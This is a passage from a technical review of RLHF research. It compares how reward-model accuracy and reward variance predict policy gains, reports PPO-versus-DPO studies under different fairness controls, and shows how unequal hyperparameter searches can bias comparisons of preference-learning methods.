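| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At 13B, the mixture raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The extra accuracy brought no measurable benefit, though it may not have done harm either, since a drop of 0.6 may be chance.

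Math was an exception. With the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the GSM8K score rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but with the 70B reward model trained on the mixture it was only 51.5, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. An experimenter would have picked the 70B UltraFeedback reward model after testing only math, but the 70B mixture reward model after testing only with AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges open-ended answers.

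The prompts used in PPO also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the UltraFeedback prompts with questions from the GSM8K training set, their best policy, trained with a 70B reward model, reached 62% on GSM8K. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on math prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on. Malik and colleagues also got weaker policies when PPO used prompts that the reward models had not been trained on.

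### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offered an explanation for part of this. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but a policy in training depends on those distances. Reward variance measures them. For a prompt $x$, it is the variance of the reward over answers that the policy itself would give, which equals half the average squared gap between two such answers:

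$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

To see why it matters, take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground quickly only if the policy gives it often and its reward is well above average. If all the common answers get nearly the same reward, hardly anything moves.

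Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward model X | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward model Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 1 gives it | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Policy 2 gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Reward model X ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model Y wrongly ranks B above A, so its accuracy is two out of three. The next table shows the reward variance for each combination and how fast the true reward changes at the start of training.

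| | Reward variance | Initial change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 with X | 0.020 | +0.010 |
| Policy 1 with Y | 0.248 | +0.096 |
| Policy 2 with X | 0.204 | +0.022 |
| Policy 2 with Y | 0.020 | −0.002 |

Policy 1 mostly gives B and C. X scores these almost the same and gives a much higher score only to A, which appears once in fifty answers. Y scores B a full point above C, so the policy quickly drops C, and the true reward rises almost ten times as fast as with X, even though X is perfectly accurate. Policy 2 has nearly stopped giving C, so its reward depends mainly on the choice between A and B. X is clearly better for this policy, and Y makes it slightly worse.

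Which reward model trains the better policy also depends on the length of training. Policy 1 does better with Y when training is short. If it trains on Y for long enough, though, it settles on B, with a true reward of 0.8. With X it would eventually reach A, which has a higher true reward.

Razin and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by any fixed amount. This minimum scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes it ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient might still grow quickly once training begins, so Razin and colleagues also showed that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps the gradient small for a long time.

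Their second theorem states that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. Their third states that the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the starting policy changes, as it does for X and Y above. Both proofs assume a policy like the one in the example, with a separate logit for each answer. All three theorems also assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The theorems therefore prove that these outcomes are possible, but finding out how often they occur requires experiments.

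Best-of-n is different because it uses only the reward model's ranking of responses. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted best-of-16 performance well but PPO performance poorly.

### Does it happen in real models?

In their first experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model and Pythia, an open 2.8B model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labeled. One was trained only on the policy's own answers, another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other three on mixtures of the two. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative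 of PPO that needs no critic.

Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same overall scale, measured across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so low variance was not simply a matter of rewards that needed multiplying by a constant. The models still differed in how much of their variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt, which are the only differences that help the policy learn. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer to an easy prompt and low scores to every answer to a hard one, the policy learns nothing from that variation. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up 63% of the total variance for the reward model trained on the policy's own answers, 31% for the one trained only on UltraFeedback, 26% for the gold model and 11% for its shrunken copy.

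Training on the shrunken copy raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, even though those misranked at least a third of the policy's answer pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner with the proxies than with the gold model, and in some cases fell, which is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

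After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83. For accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs, it was −0.51, in large part because the experimenters had deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The result for variance alone didn't hold up well in other setups. With a 1B Pythia policy, the correlation fell to 0.41. When Razin and colleagues did the 1B policy's SFT on UltraFeedback data instead of AlpacaFarm's, it fell to 0.26, and the combined measure's correlation fell to 0.29. The five trained reward models had similar variances in that setup, so differences in variance could explain little. Each correlation is also based on only a few reward models. The experiment is convincing about reward models with very low variance, but much less so about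 using variance to rank ordinary ones.

In the second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four reward models that people actually download, ranging from 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each with six starting policies and ran every combination three times. The table gives the average gain in gold score, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading. The researchers set the scale separately for each policy, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

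| Starting policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

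The two Llama 1B policies share a base model and differ only in later training. The Tulu reward model beat GRM-Llama by 0.042 for one policy and lost to it by 0.027 for the other. Both gaps are roughly five standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

GRM-Llama, which has the highest RewardBench score, came first for all three of the larger policies (about 3 billion parameters), so the reversal seen at the smaller size did not recur. However, its lead on the Instruct model is too small to be meaningful. This is weak evidence that the choice of reward model matters less for larger policies, because the comparison covers only two sizes and four reward models.

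The last column shows that high reward variance is not enough on its own. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score each time, but little of that rise carried over to the gold score because RM-Gemma was inaccurate.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by a different research team, reports a similar case with language models as judges. An accurate 8B judge gave nearly identical rewards to all the answers in each group, while a 1.7B judge gave more varied rewards and trained the stronger policy. The paper checked this variation on only eight groups of four answers per judge.

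### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy may predict so little partly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, using categories that follow from the rate formula above.

A reward model's error is usually harmless if the policy almost never gives the wrongly scored answer, or if that answer still gets less than the policy's average reward, because training then lowers its probability anyway. The familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad answer, but a middling reward can also do harm if the policy gives that answer often, since the policy may drift toward it and get stuck.

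For the same reason, an error in the reward can help. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and three others −1. The policy initially gave the mediocre answer half the time and the best one 5% to 15% of the time. Trained on the true rewards, it shifted toward the mediocre answer and stalled there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

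They saw something similar in a 1.7B Qwen3 model that had to satisfy two formatting constraints in every answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it met both could teach it both, though in one setting this worked in only about half of the runs. So the choice of reward can bias a comparison even when a program checks the answers.

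Shang and colleagues then built the benign errors into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It counts a preference example as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average reward:

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x, y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of ten answers sampled from the policy. The same reward model can therefore get different scores for different policies.

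To test it, they trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Each policy was trained with 13 reward models and three seeds per reward model, for a total of 156 runs. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than plain accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was an even worse predictor, with negative correlations.

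The reward model with the best published RewardBench 2 score, an 8B model from Skywork, ranked between tenth and twelfth of 13 for all four policies. The choice of judge may explain part of this, because ArmoRM was again the gold model and the Skywork model agreed with it less often than ten of the others did. But Shang and colleagues saw similar overall trends when they used a GPT model to compare answers instead.

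The most striking case was a small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward. It was the best of the 13 for the OLMo policy, with a gain of 0.281. But it lowered the gold score of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by 1.945, while every other reward model raised that score by 0.35 to 0.46. It also made the Qwen policy worse. Neither accuracy measure predicted this. On the Llama policy's training prompts, it ranked ahead of seven other reward models on plain accuracy and in the middle on harm-aware accuracy.

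### Crossing reward models with policies

The same issues affect a comparison of two training methods. If both methods use the same reward model and starting policy, the result may reflect how well that pair suits each method. Razin and colleagues' data contain an example, although they didn't set out to compare methods. They repeated the 1B part of their second experiment with GRPO in place of RLOO. The table shows RLOO's gain in gold score minus GRPO's.

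| Starting policy | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | +0.081 | +0.045 | +0.072 | +0.028 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | −0.003 | −0.010 | +0.046 | −0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.035 | −0.045 | −0.042 | −0.039 |

Results from a single combination of policy and reward model can easily be misleading. RLOO does better on Pythia but worse on the Instruct model. On the Llama SFT policy, it clearly wins with the Tulu reward model and ties with the other three. Both methods ran with the same settings, without separate tuning, so these results can't establish which is better.

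Comparing the methods on every combination of several reward models and several policies shows whether the best method depends on the reward model. If one method wins in every combination, its advantage doesn't depend on which of these reward models is used, but if the winner changes with the reward model, there is an interaction between method and reward model.

The reward models should come from different developers. In *PoEM* (2026), a weighted sum of five smaller Skywork reward models explained 87% of the variance in the 8B Skywork model's scores for answers to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. The Skywork models were all trained on the same preference data, so testing a method with three of them would be close to testing it with one.

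Testing every combination of two methods, three reward models and three policies, with five seeds each, takes 90 runs. At the 768 GPU-hours that Malik and colleagues needed for a PPO run, that is about 69,000 GPU-hours, more than the 55,000 their entire project used. Razin and colleagues kept compute low by training small policies, which needed two GPUs at 1B and four at 3B. Another way to save compute is to test three reward models on one policy, then two more policies with one of those reward models. This takes only 50 runs, but it can miss a problem specific to one pairing of reward model and policy, like the one between internlm2 and Llama 1B.

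Measuring accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own answers before training takes little compute and can rule out a reward model with almost no variance. However, these measurements go out of date as the policy changes. In a toy problem from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that was accurate at the start quickly lost accuracy during training, and the true reward rose and then fell. Neither accuracy measure predicted the internlm2 failure, so it is also sensible to do a short trial run of each reward model with each policy, scored by a separate judge, before running the full grid.

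## PPO against DPO: equal data, unequal verdicts

In early 2024, ChatGPT and other leading products relied on PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Three research teams compared the two methods that year, each controlling for something different. Their results for DPO range from slightly behind PPO to complete failure.

### A perfect grader for code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, began with an argument that DPO can go wrong in a way that PPO can't. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the data contain a single pair, in which A beats B. If the policy gives A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

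$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss is lowest whenever $b$ is zero, so a policy that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes it. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference never gives. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the failure can't be this extreme in practice. But in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data.

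Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. A reward model not used in training scored the SFT model 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718. GPT-4 compared the DPO and PPO models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%.

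For code, Xu and colleagues used two collections of programming-contest problems, APPS and CodeContest, and replaced PPO's reward model with test suites. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO on APPS, they had the starting model generate five programs per problem and used the tests to label each one correct or incorrect. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred answer. The table shows the percentage of introductory APPS problems that Code Llama, Meta's coding model, solved with at least one of five programs.

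| Model size | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO minus SFT | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 | −0.6 | +8.5 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 | +5.8 | +10.2 |

PPO's gain over SFT grew with model size, including on the hardest problems, where it went from −0.4 to +1.0 to +5.2 points. PPO's lead over DPO shows no such trend on the introductory problems. At 7B, PPO beat DPO by 8.5 points only because DPO had damaged the model, and plain SFT beat both. The evidence that PPO's gain over SFT grows with size is weak, because it comes from three sizes of one model family, with one score for each.

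On CodeContest, which is harder, Xu and colleagues tested only the 34B model. It wrote 1,000 programs per problem, checked them on the public tests and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems. The PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a 41B system built for programming contests. The DPO model solved none, and much of what it wrote was meaningless.

A score of zero means that training destroyed the model's ability to code. Several choices made this more likely. DPO's pairs came from the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, which may look very different from what Code Llama would write. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate. For PPO, they made 16 passes over the problems and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. If they had selected the DPO checkpoint the same way and included the model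 from before DPO training as a candidate, they would probably have reported a score near 15%.

The two methods also had unequal access to the tests. The tests correctly graded every new program PPO wrote, while DPO on CodeContest learned from a fixed set of pairs. The result is useful to anyone who has a reliable test suite, but it is much weaker evidence about learning from human preferences, where new labels are expensive.

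### Three settings that rescued PPO

PPO's success on code depended on three additions to a basic version with a batch size of 64. Advantage normalization rescales each batch's estimates of how much better each answer did than expected. A larger batch averages each update over more answers. The third addition replaces the frozen reference copy in the KL penalty with one that slowly follows the policy. Xu and colleagues made these changes one at a time, using the 7B model for dialogue and the 34B model for code. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 1,000 programs is correct.

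| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

If the comparison had used basic PPO, DPO would have won on APPS by 34.2 to 18.0. But on dialogue, basic PPO already beat DPO easily and the additions hardly mattered, so an experimenter who tuned PPO only on dialogue would have had no reason to adopt them. The moving reference also lets PPO's policy drift further from the SFT model for the same penalty, which a single round of DPO doesn't allow.

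DPO was more sensitive to its data. Xu and colleagues showed this with SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 comparisons labeled for helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama 2 7B model that had undergone SFT on a general instruction dataset. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Additional SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO, each on newly written and labeled answers, raised it to 99.9%.

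With the same model and test, PPO's lead in safety ranged from 44 points to zero, depending on how the experimenters prepared DPO's data. PPO's answers were still clearly more helpful than those from the four-round DPO model.

### Equal labels

Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same preference labels. They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with general instruction training, as the policy and tested it on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Before comparing algorithms, they trained the policy with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. The table shows some of the results.

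| Preference data for DPO | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall ratings | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect ratings | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

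The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. Size explains little of this, since half a million pairs from SHP-2, which uses votes on web posts, helped less than 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer. The choice of test matters too. Data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers, improved instruction following by 6.5 points but made safety much worse, so someone who tested only instruction following would have rated it one of the better datasets.

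To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues picked five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. Chatbot Arena 2023 had only 20,465. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took the prompts for policy training from those pairs too.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
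| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect ratings | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO won on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. A paired t-test on the five differences gives p = 0.04, so the lead is fairly consistent across datasets, at least for this policy. It is also small, equal to what DPO gained when Ivison and colleagues computed UltraFeedback's labels from ratings of separate aspects, such as helpfulness, instead of from the overall rating.

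Unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation, because they searched over settings for both methods in pilot runs. A second policy, built on Llama 3 8B, gave a similar lead of 0.8 points on UltraFeedback.

The overall average combines larger differences that partly cancel out. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO's safety score was 79.4 and DPO's was 67.3. DPO would have had the higher average if truthfulness had counted twice as much and coding had been left out.

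### What "the same data" means

The answers the policy wrote during PPO added no new judgments about quality, because the reward model that scored them was trained only on the shared pairs. But PPO did get scores for the policy's current answers, which a fixed dataset can't provide. Giving both methods the same labels is therefore a sensible rule when labels are the scarce resource. Xu and colleagues' code experiments broke this rule, because the test suite gave PPO new, correct labels throughout training.

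DPO looks more favorable when computing time is scarce. Ivison and colleagues needed three days for a PPO run and about ten hours for its reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO on UltraFeedback. They had reduced the datasets to save compute, and three of the five had more pairs available. Earlier DPO runs on larger versions of those three datasets scored higher than PPO did on the reduced versions.

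| Preference data | DPO on the larger set | PPO on 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (500,000 pairs) | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (158,530) | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (180,099) | 59.2 | 58.7 |

If DPO's training time grows in proportion to the data, even the largest of these runs would take about 74 hours, less than the 82 that PPO and its reward model need. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and a reward model trained on all the pairs might help PPO as well. Still, which method wins on these three datasets depends on whether the experimenter matches them by number of labels or by training time.

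### Equal KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked a narrower question. PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its critic, its separate reward model and its use of new answers. The team, from Google DeepMind, wanted to isolate the last of these, so they used one loss for both sides. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO. In the notation used earlier for DPO, its loss is

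$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$.

In the offline version, the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model picked the winner. Both the policy and the preference model had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter gold model had labeled the original pairs, and it also judged the finished policies against a strong fixed opponent. Tang and colleagues ran both versions on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

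At equal KL from the SFT model, the online version generally won more often on all four datasets. KL can mislead when methods use it differently, as Gao and colleagues had warned, but online training also reached a higher peak win rate on every dataset, and comparing peaks doesn't depend on KL. The difference between peaks was large for summarization and helpfulness and small for the other two. Tuning can't easily explain the result, because the team searched over learning rate, $\beta$ and training length for the offline version and used one fixed configuration for the online version. The team did not match compute, and online training needs more.

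Tang and colleagues then tested several possible explanations, including coverage, the idea that an online run sees a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset to train a new policy. In their original order, the pairs reproduced the online run almost exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but random order gave results little better than ordinary offline training, even though the answers and labels were identical. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled pairs came close to online performance. Coverage alone is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the policy trains on each answer while it is still likely to write something similar.

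Another possible explanation was that the offline answers were too poor to learn from. To test this, the team had a trained online policy write both answers in every pair, and the gold model labeled them. Offline training on these much better answers barely improved on the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues had a similar result with DPO. They built three sets of 10,000 pairs from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, and DPO's average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

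The online version may benefit from a better judge. Tang and colleagues found that the separate preference model picked winners more accurately than the offline policies did when used as judges. But among the offline policies, the more accurate judges did not write better answers, and the online policies, which wrote the best answers, had an accuracy slightly below 50% on the original pairs. Offline training also lowered the probability of the winning answers in its own dataset. It could still reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the losing answers even further.

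The fourth possible explanation was the loss function, so Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that imitates the winning answer and ignores the losing one. The online version still did better, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain most of the gap for methods that only imitate.

Finally, they trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The offline version slowly closed some of the gap as the policies grew, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would ever disappear. The largest models were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, which makes the trend less certain.

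Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, the policy's starting point. Pairs between two later checkpoints of an online run worked poorly, even when the answers differed a lot in quality.

### What the three designs support together

All three teams found that training on the policy's own new answers worked better, though each defined a fair comparison differently. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result because the designs have different weaknesses. Xu and colleagues gave PPO extra labels on code and tuned it more carefully than DPO. Ivison and colleagues equalized the labels and tuned both methods. Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline version.

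The evidence that PPO itself is the better algorithm is weaker. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues also trained DPO on newly generated answers labeled by a reward model. This raised the reward from 0.611 to 0.678, closing almost two thirds of the gap to PPO's 0.718. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat this version by only 36 to 28, with 36 ties. On code, DPO did badly even when trained on answers from its own starting model, but those runs had the tuning problems described above.

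The size of PPO's advantage over DPO probably depends on how much the preference data differ from what the policy would write. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO did worst when the starting model had never trained on similar answers. Their 13B coding model averaged 0.24% on APPS when DPO started from the pretrained weights and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. The same change raised PPO's average only from 13.8% to 15.1%. Ivison and colleagues started from a broadly trained SFT model and found that PPO led by less than a point.

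Findings on model size differ. PPO's gains grew with size in Xu and colleagues' code experiments, while the advantage of online methods shrank slightly in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Ivison and colleagues didn't test a series of sizes.

### Which model falls short

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026, first posted in May 2025), Shi, Song and colleagues offered a theory of when PPO or DPO should perform better. The usual proof that DPO and reward-model training reach the same policy assumes that both networks can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

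| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | PPO-style training at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy model is too limited but the reward model is not, the reward model still learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning finds the best available policy. DPO instead looks for the policy whose probabilities best fit the preference labels. When no available policy fits them all, the closest fit may not earn the highest reward. Shi and colleagues proved that training DPO on new answers from the policy doesn't always remove this disadvantage. If only the reward model is too limited, PPO optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO is unaffected.

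With limited data, there is a further reason to expect DPO to lag. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its first choice must already take into account everything that might follow. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues built a two-token example in which the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the estimation errors are of order

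$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for reward learning,} \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the two errors are about 345/$n$ and 1,000/$n$, ignoring constants. Achieving the smaller error requires an estimator that exploits the sparsity, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't use one.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774M-parameter model, with three seeds. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicted, PPO-style training did better with the weak policy and a perfect reward, and an online form of DPO did better with the weak reward model.

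They also cite the 2024 results of Xu and of Ivison as support. This is less convincing, because neither team measured what its models could represent. A test suite is a perfect reward, so a PPO win on code is consistent with the theory. But PPO's lead should shrink as the policy model grows, because a larger model should come closer to representing the best policy. On APPS, the lead was largest at 34B. The theory doesn't cover DPO's score of zero on CodeContest, because it assumes that the pairs come from the reference model.

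### One method, five datasets

Ivison and colleagues tried 14 datasets with DPO, all on a single 13B policy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They kept DPO and its training settings fixed, varied only the preference data, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. The table leaves out the two datasets that usually did worst, HelpSteer and a collection of code pairs. ORPO here refers to a dataset, not the training method of the same name.

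| Starting model | SFT | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 56.04 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 46.66 | 46.45 | 49.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 62.05 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 47.08 | 47.26 | 50.02 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 45.69 | 49.55 | 52.04 |
| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 43.69 | 44.88 | 46.88 |
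| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 34.05 | 35.13 | 36.57 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 35.68 | 36.56 | 38.74 |

Among the five original datasets, TuluDPO came first for every model. The gap between the best and worst of the five ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points. That is several times PPO's average lead over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, though the benchmarks differ. Djuhera and colleagues didn't equalize the datasets' sizes, and TuluDPO is by far the largest, at roughly 270,000 pairs.

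Djuhera and colleagues also built UltraMix, a selection from the five datasets, and its results are evidence that size is not the whole explanation. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs and beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. They kept mostly pairs with well-written prompts in which a separate reward model also scored the preferred answer higher. In four of the five original datasets, this reward model's scores contradicted the label on 20 to 30% of the pairs. UltraMix's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because they revised the selection twice after seeing where earlier versions did badly on the same benchmarks.

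Whether the ORPO or UltraFeedback dataset gave better results depended on the model. ORPO was ahead by 0.1 to 0.7 points on three of the four larger models. UltraFeedback was ahead on OLMo 2 7B and on all four smaller models. Its largest lead was 3.9 points on SmolLM3, where training on ORPO gave a worse result than SFT alone. The better dataset seems to depend on model size, but the models also differ in developer and SFT data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

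## Equal tuning for every method: the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks of preference losses

Djuhera and colleagues could keep DPO's settings fixed because they were comparing datasets. Researchers who compare training methods have to tune each one. Otherwise, a new method tuned by its inventors will probably beat an older one left at its defaults, even when the new method is no better. The most important settings are usually β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

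Tuning can matter more than whether a model gets preference training at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model with DPO at many combinations of learning rate and β. The best combination scored 295 Elo points above the worst, an expected win rate of 84.5% in head-to-head comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points (73.3%), and the worst combinations made the model worse than SFT alone.

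### Unequal searches

Most researchers tune their baselines, but often over a narrower range than their own method. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss that needs no reference model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. They tuned the older methods too. *SimPER* (2025) reused their search strategy and lists the ranges. At each of four learning rates, DPO got three values of β, for 12 runs in total, while SimPO got twelve combinations of β and γ, for 48 runs.

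A longer search produces a higher best score even if the methods are equally good. Suppose scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 12 runs will be about 3.3 points above the average, and the best of 48 about 4.5 points above it. SimPO would then lead by 1.2 points through search alone. This estimate is rough because neighboring settings tend to give similar scores.

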